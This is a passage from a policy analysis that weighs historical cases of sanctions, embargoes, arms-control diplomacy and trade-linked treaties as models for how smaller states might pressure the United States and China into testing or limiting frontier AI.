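In October 1973, during Israel's war with Egypt and Syria, Arab oil producers began to cut their output. They said they would continue until Israel left the land it had occupied in 1967. When President Nixon asked Congress for $2.2 billion in aid to Israel, the producers also stopped selling oil to the United States, and soon afterwards to the Netherlands.

The ban on sales to these two countries did little by itself, because oil companies supplied them with oil from elsewhere and sent Arab oil to other buyers. The cuts in output did far more damage. By January 1974 the price had risen from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12, for supporters and opponents of the Arab cause alike. Western Europe and Japan, which relied more on Arab oil than the United States did, issued statements closer to the Arab position within weeks.

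The American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, negotiated a limited Israeli withdrawal near the Suez Canal in January. Most of the producers lifted the ban in March, when Israel still held nearly all the occupied land. Hufbauer and colleagues gave the embargo a 9, the lowest score that counts as a success. Pape called it a failure, because neither the United States nor the Netherlands changed its policy towards Israel. Kissinger had his own reasons to seek a settlement, including drawing Egypt away from the Soviet Union. The embargo may have hurried him, but the producers did not get what they demanded.

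The oil producers did make a great deal of money, because the price rose by more than their sales fell. Suppliers of AI chips could not expect the same if they stopped selling to the United States, because most of the computing power goes there and no other customer could replace it. They could instead sell less to everyone and charge more, as the oil producers did. But the richest American companies could outbid everyone else for the remaining chips, and the coalition's own members would go short.

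The embargo also became harder to repeat. In 1974 oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency to share supplies in an emergency, and in 1975 the United States passed a law to create a strategic oil reserve. Chips are harder to stockpile than oil because they soon become outdated, but the United States could respond to a chip embargo by building more factories at home.

### China's rare-earth controls

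Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which are needed for strong magnets in cars, aircraft and missiles. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced large new tariffs, China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within weeks carmakers were running short, and Ford stopped work at a Chicago factory for a week.

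The two governments agreed a truce in May that lowered the main American tariffs on Chinese goods from 145% to 30%. Rare earths were only part of the pressure for a truce, since the high tariffs had also stopped much of the trade between the two countries and alarmed American retailers. When magnet deliveries remained slow, the United States restricted sales of chip-design software and other goods to China, then lifted those restrictions after further talks. In July it let Nvidia resume selling its H20 AI chip to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described this as part of the bargain over magnets.

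The dispute escalated again in the autumn. In late September the United States extended its export controls to companies at least half owned by Chinese firms on its blacklist. China replied in October with much wider controls, which would have covered some foreign products containing even traces of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. On 30 October he met Xi Jinping in South Korea, and both governments suspended their new rules for a year. Trump also halved a 20% tariff he had imposed over fentanyl. China kept its April licensing system but promised to make licences easier to get.

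The United States had conceded on export controls, which its officials usually treated as a matter of security rather than trade. But it gave up little, and its concessions were easy to reverse. It suspended a month-old rule and reduced tariffs it had introduced earlier that year. A magnet shortage would have shut factories, and nobody doubted that China could maintain one. In the rule above, *p* and *S* were high and *C* was low.

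A testing requirement would also be a small concession, so a coalition might hope to repeat China's success. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have market shares in parts of the chip industry as large as China's in rare earths. Like China, they could use licences to slow deliveries quickly, then speed them up again once the United States accepted the test.

They would struggle to make their threat as believable as China's, however. China could act alone, and it does not rely on American troops or weapons. The four chip suppliers would have to agree, and Washington could weaken the pressure by winning over just one of them. American officials also began to prepare for the next shortage. In July 2025 the Defense Department bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs the country's main rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. New chip factories, like new mines and refineries,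 take years to build, so the suppliers' threat would remain useful for some time. But using it would speed up the search for replacements.

China used its leverage to obtain lower tariffs and more AI chips. Neither government made the safety of AI a condition of the truce.

### How Russia adapted

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and others froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. They also cut major Russian banks off from the main international payment-messaging system and stopped selling Russia many advanced goods. In April the IMF predicted that the Russian economy would shrink by 8.5% in 2022. It shrank by 1% to 2%, then grew by about 4% in each of the next two years.

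Russia had prepared for this by building up reserves and its own card-payment system after earlier sanctions in 2014. In 2022 the central bank raised interest rates to 20% and limited transfers abroad, which stopped a run on the banks. The government then spent heavily on the war, and exporters sold their oil to China and India at a discount. Traders moved much of it in a "shadow fleet" of old tankers with obscure owners. The KSE Institute, a research centre in Kyiv, reported in November 2026 that tankers under sanctions had carried more than a quarter of Russia's liquefied natural gas exports in the third quarter.

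Adapting to the sanctions hurt Russia's economy. Growth slowed to about 1% in 2025, and Russian companies paid more for foreign machinery and electronics that they had to smuggle or buy through other countries. Russia found new customers for its oil more easily than new suppliers of advanced technology, so a coalition would probably do better to withhold chips than to stop buying American or Chinese goods. But the sanctions have not made Russia withdraw from Ukraine, even though the countries imposing them produce more than half of the world's output and Russia only about 2%.

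The Italian research institute IAI argues that Western sanctions are becoming less likely to succeed as cooperation declines and possible targets prepare for them. The United States and China have far more money to prepare with than Russia does, and they would also have plenty of countries to trade with. At least six of the 20 countries that signed the Call for Control never joined the sanctions on Russia: Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. India went from buying almost no Russian oil before the war to getting more than a third of its imported crude from Russia. A coalition would need India's population to meet the threshold proposed by Conjecture and ControlAI.

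## Have smaller states restrained great powers' weapons before?

Smaller states have influenced great powers' weapons programmes without using sanctions, but mostly in limited ways. Pacific governments affected how France tested its bombs and probably how many it exploded, and Ireland began the diplomacy that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Diplomacy alone did not make a great power give up a weapon it considered vital in any of the best-known cases.

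### New Zealand's ban on nuclear ships

David Lange's Labour Party won New Zealand's 1984 election on a promise to make the country a nuclear-free zone, which meant keeping out ships that carried nuclear weapons or ran on nuclear power. Lange did not ask the United States to scrap any weapons. According to *Cold War abates*, an entry in the government's encyclopedia, Te Ara, many New Zealanders wanted the ban and also wanted to stay in ANZUS, their defence pact with Australia and the United States.

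The US Navy would not reveal which of its ships carried nuclear weapons. When Washington asked to send the USS *Buchanan*, an old destroyer that could carry them but probably did not, Lange's government could not check. It refused the ship on 4 February 1985. Within days the United States cut its visible military and intelligence ties with New Zealand, and Secretary of State George Shultz confirmed that the American security guarantee was over, according to NZHistory's *USS Buchanan refused entry to New Zealand*. In September 1986 Washington formally suspended its obligations under the pact, calling New Zealand "a friend, but not an ally", according to ADST, which collects American diplomats' recollections. Washington did not impose trade sanctions. New Zealand wrote the ban into law in 1987.

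The punishment was severe for a dispute over one old ship because American officials feared that more important allies, above all Japan, would copy the ban, though none of the major allies did.

The ban kept American warships out of New Zealand's ports for three decades, but it did not change American nuclear forces. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered tactical nuclear weapons off the navy's surface ships, which removed most of the practical reason for the dispute. But he was responding to the collapse of Soviet power and wanted Moscow to withdraw its own weapons. In 2012 the United States announced that it would resume military cooperation, although the ban was still in force. The Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Free New Zealand After Panetta Comes Calling* (2012) called this an overdue admission that the ban was compatible with an alliance. New Zealand had also sent troops to Afghanistan,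 which probably helped restore cooperation.

New Zealand could do without the American security guarantee because it is remote and no country was threatening to invade it. Few American allies in Europe or East Asia were as safe from attack.

### French tests in the Pacific

In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice to stop its nuclear tests. France had been exploding bombs in the atmosphere above its Polynesian atolls since 1966, and radioactive fallout drifted across the region. France replied that the court plainly had no jurisdiction and stayed away from the hearings. In June the court ordered France to avoid tests that caused fallout on Australian or New Zealand territory until the court decided the case. France carried out another series of tests that summer and one more series in 1974.

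In June 1974 the French presidency announced that France would soon be able to test underground, "in view of the stage reached" in its nuclear programme. That December, in *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)*, the International Court of Justice decided by nine votes to six that the case no longer had a purpose because New Zealand had obtained what it wanted. The court did not rule on whether atmospheric tests were legal, but it held that France's public statements were legally binding, even though France had signed nothing and received nothing in return.

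France's explanation for moving its tests underground is plausible. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had agreed in 1963 to test only underground, and France could follow once it had the technical means. The lawsuit and the protests gave it another reason to hurry, and the judgment made the move harder to reverse. But France kept testing beneath the atolls until it declared a moratorium in 1992.

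In June 1995 the new French president, Jacques Chirac, ended the moratorium and announced eight more tests. New Zealand returned to the court, which dismissed its request in September because the 1974 judgment had dealt only with atmospheric tests. That left protest and boycotts. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *France Resumes Nuclear Tests*, Western Samoa and Tuvalu stayed away from the South Pacific Games in Tahiti and Fiji's hotel association stopped buying French wine, but only Japan's criticism had a noticeable effect in Paris. A wine boycott in Europe was blamed for a 5% fall in Bordeaux exports (Los Angeles Times' *Vintage Protest*).

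Chirac ended the tests after the sixth, in January 1996. Paradowski (2021) writes that criticism, protests and boycotts forced him to stop. The Los Angeles Times' *France Ends Nuclear Tests, to Press for Ban* reported that Chirac said six successful tests were enough but added that he was "not insensitive to public opinion", and that his government was worried about $17 billion of yearly exports to the region. The boycott did little economic damage. The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Test Costs Dwarfed Benefits* reported that a dip in sales of expensive wines was almost the only economic cost, and quoted a French analyst, Dominique Moïsi, who thought the main damage was diplomatic.

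Chirac had also planned from the start to end the tests. Kimpavita Press' *France's final nuclear tests in the South Pacific 30 years on* notes that he said in 1995 that this series would allow France to sign a worldwide test ban by the autumn of 1996. The campaign therefore probably prevented two explosions in the Pacific and made it harder for France to reverse that decision. It also put Pacific governments in a good position to seek further commitments. Their 1985 treaty had declared the region a nuclear-free zone and included protocols for the nuclear powers to sign. France, Britain and the United States signed them in March 1996.

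### How an Irish resolution became a treaty

In 1958 Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, proposed at the UN that states with nuclear weapons stop supplying them to others, in return for a promise from all other states not to make them. The State Department called his resolution "potentially dangerous", according to *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*. NATO governments objected because the United States was planning to share nuclear weapons with them. Critics in the Irish parliament complained that a tiny country had no business telling the great powers what to do.

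The Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor* describes how Aiken wore down the opposition. In the first year he withdrew his draft and asked for a vote on only one paragraph, which said that more nuclear states would make peace harder to keep. It passed by 37 votes to none, with 44 abstentions. He won fuller resolutions in 1959 and 1960, then waited for John F. Kennedy to take office, whose administration was willing to overrule its reluctant allies. Irish diplomats worded the next draft to avoid the question of nuclear sharing. The General Assembly adopted it unanimously on 4 December 1961, the first time the two superpowers had voted the same way on arms control there.

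Washington and Moscow then took over, jointly chairing the Geneva committee that negotiated the treaty. Aiken kept Ireland out of the details because he thought only the nuclear powers could settle them. The talks lasted until 1968. By then China had tested a bomb, the United States had dropped its plan for a NATO nuclear fleet, and the Soviet Union badly wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands. The treaty gave both superpowers what they wanted without requiring either to give up any warheads, which is the most likely reason it passed. Aiken's resolution gave them a formula that most of the world had already accepted.

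An AI treaty on the same pattern would stop other countries from building frontier models without restricting American or Chinese developers. The United States and China might well agree to that, but it would do nothing about the danger that worries the signatories of the Call for Control.

### What did Article VI obtain?

The non-nuclear states renounced the bomb in return for a promise, in Article VI of the treaty, that every member would negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament. The article sets no deadline or penalty. The non-nuclear states must open their nuclear sites to inspectors, but nobody inspects the nuclear powers to see whether they are keeping the promise.

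The number of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,187 at the start of 2026, mainly because Washington and Moscow made agreements with each other as the Cold War ended. But the number available for military use has risen from 9,272 in 2017 to 9,745, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026). Norwegian People's Aid campaigns for a complete ban, but its figures draw on the Federation of American Scientists, whose counts other researchers also use. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, leaving those weapons without binding limits for the first time since 1972 (UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026)).

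Members review the treaty every five years, and the last three conferences, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, ended without agreement. A dispute between the United States and Iran blocked agreement in 2026. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reported that the draft had already lost its direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate new limits. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) blamed the five nuclear-armed members for the lack of any meaningful step towards disarmament.

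The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, so non-nuclear states could withhold their support when its members decided in May 1995 whether to renew it. The members made it permanent in exchange for commitments that included finishing a test ban treaty by 1996. The United States and China signed the test ban but never ratified it, and it has not entered into force. Governments bargaining over AI would do better to accept an agreement that expires unless the leading powers have met stated conditions by a set date.

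### Treaties made without the great powers

Anti-personnel mines explode when someone steps on or near them, and they can kill civilians decades after a war. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, was tired of talks in which any one government could block a ban, so he invited other countries to return to Ottawa and sign one by the end of 1997. Campaigners had already made the injuries widely known, often through survivors' own accounts. The United States asked for an exception for its mines in Korea, but the other negotiators refused. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty without the United States, Russia or China.

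American conduct nevertheless moved towards the treaty for years. As Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, recounts, the United States stopped producing new mines and became the largest funder of mine clearance. It used only one munition between 1991 and 2014, in Afghanistan in 2002, according to Just Security. The treaty cannot take all the credit, since Congress had stopped exports in 1992, and the army had little need for mines in the wars it was fighting. American policy has since gone back and forth:

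| Date | President | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Obama | No use outside the Korean peninsula |
| 2020 | Trump | Obama's limit cancelled |
| 2022 | Biden | Limit restored, with a ban on most transfers |
| Late 2024 | Biden | Mines for Ukraine, as an exception |
| December 2025 | Trump | Use allowed anywhere, if the mines disarm themselves |

The Department of War (2025) kept one important limit in its December memorandum. American forces still may not use mines that stay dangerous indefinitely, and every activated mine must be designed to destroy itself within 30 days. These rules are stricter in some respects than a 1996 mine protocol, which the United States accepted. The United States has therefore kept to the rules it agreed to, but each president has felt free to rewrite the policy based on a treaty the country never joined.

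The treaty also lost members. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025 and left on 27 December, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February (Brussels Signal (2025)). All five cited the threat from Russia, which never joined. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again. The departures left 161 members, still most of the world's countries, but they show how a ban weakens when a dangerous neighbour stays outside it. Finland, Estonia and Latvia signed the Call for Control a few months later, but they might leave an AI agreement just as quickly if Russia gained an advantage by ignoring it.

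The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which the UN adopted in 2017, has had less effect on the states it was aimed at. It has 75 members, and all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted its first review conference in December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. Melissa Parke, who heads the campaign behind the treaty, argued that the conference had influenced them anyway, because around that time Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its tests and France had widened its compensation for victims. These are gains for the people concerned, but they deal with tests that ended decades ago, and the timing alone does not prove the conference caused them.

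Many governments that fear nuclear weapons also rely on American ones for their defence, so they stay out of the treaty. Norwegian People's Aid counts 32 such states. Twelve of the 20 countries that signed the Call for Control are among them, including Norway and Finland, which launched it.

Mines were easier to give up because armies had substitutes for them and few generals thought they would decide a war. American and Chinese leaders increasingly think AI might. If they continue to think so, they will probably reject a ban written without them, as the nuclear powers rejected the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

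### Which of these routes could work for AI?

A nuclear test is hard to hide. Seismographs around the world register underground explosions, and New Zealand could measure the fallout from atmospheric ones. Satellites can find a large data centre, but their images cannot show whether its chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Other governments may learn of an accident only if the company or its victim reports it. Diplomacy that depends on detecting a state's dangerous activity will therefore work less well for AI than for nuclear tests.

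Preparing a draft text avoids this weakness and takes few resources. Outside governments could agree now on what counts as a serious incident and how to test a model for dangerous abilities, starting with the common framework promised in Paris. If an accident or a new president then changed minds in Washington, they could offer a finished text with broad support, as Aiken did in 1961. They would have to ensure it also bound the United States and China, since both would be tempted to keep only the clauses that restrict everyone else.

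Smaller states could also mediate. Ireland's neutrality and anti-colonial past made it acceptable to both Cold War blocs and to many African and Asian governments. Singapore or Kenya might be similarly acceptable to Washington and Beijing, and could host technical talks on incidents. A mediator can help two governments find wording for an agreement only if both already want one.

Stigma works best against a narrow practice that few people would defend. A campaign against frontier AI in general would face far more resistance than the one against mines, because hundreds of millions of people use AI every week and mines had almost no civilian users. A campaign against hiding an escaped AI agent, or against letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, would be more promising. In December, the nuclear ban treaty's members asked all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control.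 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use them, so campaigners can hold both powers to that agreement.

Courts are less useful against the United States and China than New Zealand's case might suggest. The United States ended its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in 1986, and China does not accept it either, so other states can rarely sue them there without their consent. The General Assembly can ask the court for a non-binding advisory opinion. In 1996 the judges unanimously advised that states must pursue and conclude disarmament talks, but thirty years later there are no such talks. An opinion on AI could still be useful if the judges found that governments must stop companies on their territory from harming other countries. The court reached a similar conclusion about greenhouse gases in 2025,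 and lawyers already cite it in national courts. Under the 1974 judgment in New Zealand's case, a state's promise can bind it even without a treaty, which gives outside governments a reason to ask American and Chinese leaders for clear public promises about AI. A company's promise does not bind its government.

Refusing cooperation is the strongest of these tools, but it also does the most harm to the country that uses it. New Zealand's law is a useful model because it works even when a ship's weapons are secret. The prime minister may admit a warship only if satisfied that it carries no nuclear weapons, so the government can turn a ship away without proving that it carries them. A health or defence ministry could likewise refuse any AI model whose developer had not shown it to be safe. That would protect the ministry's own systems, but the developer could keep training the model in California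 or Hangzhou, just as the US Navy kept its nuclear weapons after it lost access to Auckland.

To pressure development itself, allies would have to withhold something the American government values more, such as intelligence or the use of bases. As in 1985, Washington would have reason to punish the first ally that tried this, to discourage the others. Estonia and Latvia left the mine treaty because they fear Russia, and they are unlikely to risk American protection over AI.

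## What happened when trade was tied to rules on shared dangers?

Trade penalties helped make two international rules nearly universal, one against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and one against chemical weapons. In both cases the American government wanted the rule before anyone threatened American trade. It opposed later attempts to charge foreign airlines and ships for their greenhouse gases. The EU suspended its charge on long-haul flights, and governments have postponed the shipping charge twice.

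### The ban on trade in CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields living things from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its members to halve their production and consumption of CFCs by 1998. They later agreed to phase them out almost completely by the end of 1995 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones.

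Companies could have escaped these limits by moving production to a country outside the treaty. Members therefore restricted trade with non-members in several steps, which OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes:

- From 1990 they banned imports of the main CFCs from non-members.
- From 1993 they banned exports of those CFCs to non-members.
- By May 1993 they had to ban imports of listed products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners.
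- They considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards, and decided against it in 1993. Tests for residues would have been very expensive, and in electronics there was often nothing to find.

A coalition restricting AI would face the same difficulty as in the last step. It could block access to a banned model, but it could not tell whether an engineer had used that model to design an imported car.

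South Korea was the most important country that the trade rules helped bring in. It was making a growing share of its own CFCs and could probably have become self-sufficient. But it also exported electronics worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and it risked losing its American and European customers if members banned goods made with CFCs. That threat helped persuade South Korea to join in 1992, even though members could not have enforced such a ban and dropped the idea a year later.

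The threat of trade bans was not enough for India and China, which said they would join only if rich countries helped pay for the change. Rich countries set up a fund with $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and added $80 million to cover India and China. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply, and China's consumption of the main CFCs and related chemicals nearly doubled between 1986 and 1994. The OECD concludes that nobody can separate the effect of the trade bans from that of the money, but that together they gave countries a strong reason to join. Each new member also reduced the market open to countries that had not joined.

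This is the tipping point that Conjecture and ControlAI hope to reproduce. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* also argues that a treaty can begin with a small group and expand. But the group that began the Montreal Protocol included the United States, France, Germany and Japan. The Protocol could take effect only after countries responsible for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, and American industry alone used about a third of all CFCs. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 and pressed for international limits. In 1986 DuPont, the largest American producer, announced that it could sell substitutes in volume within about five years if governments gave it a reason to.

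The treaty also let outsiders avoid the penalty without joining. UNEP's *Article 4*, the text of the trade rules, allows members to trade with a non-member that they find in full compliance and that has supplied the data to prove it. An AI coalition could copy this clause. An American president who would never sign a treaty drafted by others might still let American companies meet the coalition's testing standard.

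### Why American chemical companies wanted a treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Many of the ingredients also have peaceful uses, for example in inks, pesticides and plastics, so the treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Members may not sell non-members anything on the first list, which consists mainly of weapons such as sarin and their immediate ingredients. Three years after the treaty took effect, members had to stop trading chemicals on the second list with non-members. To sell non-members chemicals on the third list, which industry uses in large quantities, members need a certificate from the buyer's government promising peaceful use.

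The Chemical Weapons Convention was due to take effect on 29 April 1997 whether or not the United States had ratified it. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee, opposed it. The main association of American chemical manufacturers supported it, and estimated that the industry could lose up to $600 million in sales a year if the country stayed out. That was about 1% of American chemical exports, but complying cost the companies little, so they had no reason to accept even a small loss. The Senate approved the convention on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the treaty needed.

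Some senators worried about inspections of American factories, but the trade limits meant they could listen to an industry that did not mind those inspections. The limits did not have to overcome opposition from the armed forces. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the old American stockpile in 1985, and President George H. W. Bush had promised in 1991 to give up chemical weapons altogether once the treaty was in force. American negotiators had helped to write it. The treaty now has 193 members, though Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

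AI companies might play a similar part if a coalition asked for something they could easily provide. A developer that already pays for outside testing loses little when testing becomes compulsory, and it may gain if the rule burdens a careless competitor. That would give it a reason to lobby Washington for the coalition's rule, but no developer would have the same reason to lobby for a halt to AI development.

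### Charging foreign airlines

From January 2012 the EU required every airline using its airports to hold permits for its carbon emissions. The rule covered the whole journey, so a Chinese airline flying from Beijing to Frankfurt needed permits for the carbon dioxide it released over Siberia. Airlines received most of the permits free. The European Commission estimated that the scheme would add at most about €12 to the price of a return flight to New York.

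Foreign governments objected less to the cost than to the EU's claim to regulate flights outside European airspace. American airlines sued, and the EU's highest court ruled against them in December 2011. China forbade its airlines to take part without government permission. In February 2012, officials from more than twenty countries, including the United States, China, India and Russia, met in Moscow and listed possible countermeasures. Airbus complained that China was holding back approval for aircraft orders worth about $12 billion, and several European airlines joined it in asking their governments to give way.

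In November the Commission proposed suspending the charge for flights to and from countries outside the European Economic Area, saying it wanted to give the UN's aviation agency time to agree on a worldwide scheme. Two weeks later, President Obama signed a law that let his government forbid American airlines from complying. The charge remained on flights within Europe, including those by foreign airlines.

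The EU did get a worldwide scheme, CORSIA, in 2016, but it was much weaker. Airlines pay for projects meant to offset the growth of their emissions above a baseline. *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero* (Gabbatiss, 2025) quotes critics who call the scheme ineffective and dependent on cheap offsets. European pressure probably hurried the agreement. But China had found that it could punish one European exporter, Airbus, for a policy set in Brussels, and Airbus then lobbied for what China wanted.

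### The shipping charge, from approval to deadlock

Shipping produces almost 3% of the world's greenhouse gases. In April 2025 members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, approved the Net-Zero Framework. Shipowners would have to use progressively cleaner fuel from 2028. Those who missed the easier of two targets would pay $380 for each tonne of excess emissions, and those who missed only the harder one would pay $100. Countries apply IMO rules to any ship that enters their ports, so a country's shipowners would still face the rules if it stayed out of the agreement.

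Gabbatiss reports that the plan passed by 63 votes to 16, with the EU, China, India and Brazil in favour. The American delegation had left midway through the talks and warned of "reciprocal measures". Before the October vote on final adoption, it threatened supporters with visa restrictions, sanctions, port fees and limits on access to American ports, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year*.

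That vote never took place. Saudi Arabia proposed waiting a year, and its motion passed by 57 votes to 49. China voted for the delay. Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea, which had all supported the charge in April, abstained, according to Marine Link's *UN Shipping Agency Votes to Postpone Carbon Price Decision for a Year* (2025). The ports association IAPH counted 21 abstentions. Adoption needed a two-thirds majority. If every country that opposed the delay or abstained had voted to adopt, the plan would have had only 70 of 127 votes, or 55%, so it would have failed unless some supporters of the delay changed sides again.

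The plan passed easily in April, when the United States walked out, but lost its majority in October, when the United States threatened individual countries. Oil exporters opposed the charge for their own reasons, but they had also opposed it in April, so their opposition alone doesn't explain the change. Two EU members abstained rather than vote with the EU, which is a reason to doubt that Europe would stay united over AI.

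Delegates returned to the plan three times in 2026. In the spring it remained the main text for negotiation, although delegates agreed to consider alternatives. *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* (Schuler, 2026) lists Australia, Canada, Britain and the EU among its supporters and the United Arab Emirates on the American side. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* reports that in September observers thought at least two-thirds of governments favoured central pricing with rewards for cleaner ships, and that a Chinese proposal along these lines drew wide support.

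Even so, the talks in London ended on 4 December without a vote. Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that the IMO's head, Arsenio Dominguez, feared a forced decision would make the rules harder to put into practice. Delegates instead approved an outline for a new text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the outline replaces the two targets with a single one that splits at an unspecified later date. It would also let companies invest in cleaner shipping projects and earn a return on them instead of paying into a common fund.

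Talks on the text resume in April 2027. The new rules could take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would first have to comply in 2030. According to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*, Tuvalu's transport minister, Simon Kofe, said his country might take the matter to the International Court of Justice. The United States and its partners have not won a vote against the plan itself, but they have delayed it by two years and obtained a weaker draft.

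### What separates the successes from the failures?

| Case | Great powers' position | Substitutes | Main costs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone (1987) | United States pressed for it | Available within a few years | Chemical companies, some of which could sell the substitutes | Nearly every country joined within two decades |
| Chemical weapons (1993) | United States helped to write it | Armies had other weapons | Exporters, if their country stayed out | United States and China ratified in 1997 |
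| Aviation (2012) | United States and China opposed | Very little clean fuel | Airlines and passengers | EU suspended the charge on long-haul flights |
| Shipping (2025) | China backed it at first, United States opposed | Cleaner fuels, at a much higher price | Shipowners, their customers and oil exporters | Postponed twice and weakened |

American support is the clearest difference between the two successes and the other two cases. China's votes helped the shipping plan through in April 2025, and Carbon Brief still counted China among its backers in December 2026, but China's support was not enough to overcome determined American opposition. Four cases cannot prove that American support caused the successes, because those two cases also had better substitutes.

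Costs concentrated on a few companies can help or hurt a rule, depending on whether they come from staying outside the rule or from the rule itself. American chemical exporters would have lost sales if their country had stayed out of the treaty, so they lobbied for it. Airbus risked losing orders because of the EU's charge, so it lobbied against the charge. An AI coalition would do best with a penalty that falls on a few companies and that they can end by complying. It should expect the leading powers to look for a European or Japanese exporter to threaten with lost orders, as China did with Airbus.

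Ease of monitoring does not explain the difference. Governments can check an airline's emissions through its fuel purchase records more easily than they can search for a hidden stock of nerve gas. A rule needs good monitoring to work, but the two carbon charges failed for other reasons. An AI rule would be harder to monitor than the carbon charges and would also face American opposition.

Small demands, such as testing, look more promising because a substitute is available. A tested model can replace an untested one after a few weeks' delay, and it may be exactly the same model. If superintelligence were banned, nothing comparable could replace it, at least for someone who believes it would bring overwhelming power.

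### Nordhaus's climate club

Most countries gain if the world cuts its emissions, but each gains even more if the others make the cuts. To solve this problem, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a club in 2015. Each member would set a carbon price at or above an agreed minimum and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff is meant to make joining cheaper than staying out.

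A simplified version of a country's choice is that it joins when

*t* × *X* > *A*

where *t* is the tariff, *X* is the value of its exports to the club, and *A* is the net yearly cost of joining, after counting the benefit to the country of its own cuts. Suppose a country sells the club $200 billion of goods a year and joining would cost it $5 billion. A 2% tariff costs it $4 billion, so it stays out, and a 3% tariff costs $6 billion, so it joins. If other countries join first and its exports to the club reach $300 billion, 2% is enough. Nordhaus's full model also includes how tariffs change prices and how much members gain from collecting them.

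He divided the world into 15 regions and tried carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne, with tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no club lasted, and every region went back to doing very little to cut emissions. With a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to get almost every region to join. A price of $50 needed a higher tariff, and at $100 even a 10% tariff could not keep every region in the club. He also found that a duty based only on the carbon emitted in making each product would be too small to change many decisions, because most emissions come from things countries do not export.

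The same calculation gives a rough idea of what a tariff could achieve over AI. The 20 countries that signed the Call for Control, the rest of the EU and India bought about $900 billion of American goods in 2024. If American exporters bore the whole cost of a 3% tariff and sold as much as before, they would lose $27 billion a year. That would outweigh the $10 billion cost of the testing rule in the earlier example. Even a 10% tariff would cost them only $90 billion, far less than the $700 billion cost of a halt.

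Several of his assumptions make the AI case look easier than it is. He assumed that governments would change trade law to permit the tariff and that outsiders would not retaliate. His model also lets the United States and China be members, which collect the tariff rather than pay it. An AI coalition would instead be imposing the tariff on those two countries, the world's largest economies.

Partial success is also worth less with AI than with climate change. A tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever it is released, so a club covering half of all emissions can still prevent much of the damage. If half the world's developers stopped working on superintelligence and one of the others built it, the coalition would only have delayed it. Cutting emissions also gets harder gradually, whereas stopping AI work becomes much harder for a government once it thinks it is close to a decisive lead.

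### How would trade law treat an AI ban?

The United States, China and most countries that might oppose them belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its agreement on goods generally forbids members to ban imports or exports and requires them to treat one another equally. A Dutch ban on selling lithography machines to the United States would break the first rule, and a special tariff on American goods would break the second. Access to an AI model over the internet is a service, and services have a separate agreement. Under it, a country's duty to admit foreign companies depends on what it promised for each type of service. The EU made broad promises on computer services long before AI chatbots were on the market.

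Both agreements allow exceptions to protect human life or health, and a coalition could argue that untested models endanger it by helping people to make weapons. A WTO panel would ask whether the measure was necessary, whether a milder one would work, and whether the coalition was discriminating without good reason or disguising protection for its own companies. An import ban on models that had failed a biological weapons test would have a fair chance of being allowed, but a tariff on American soya beans would have very little, because the beans have no connection with the danger. WTO panels are therefore more likely to permit the narrow penalties that Nordhaus found too weak.

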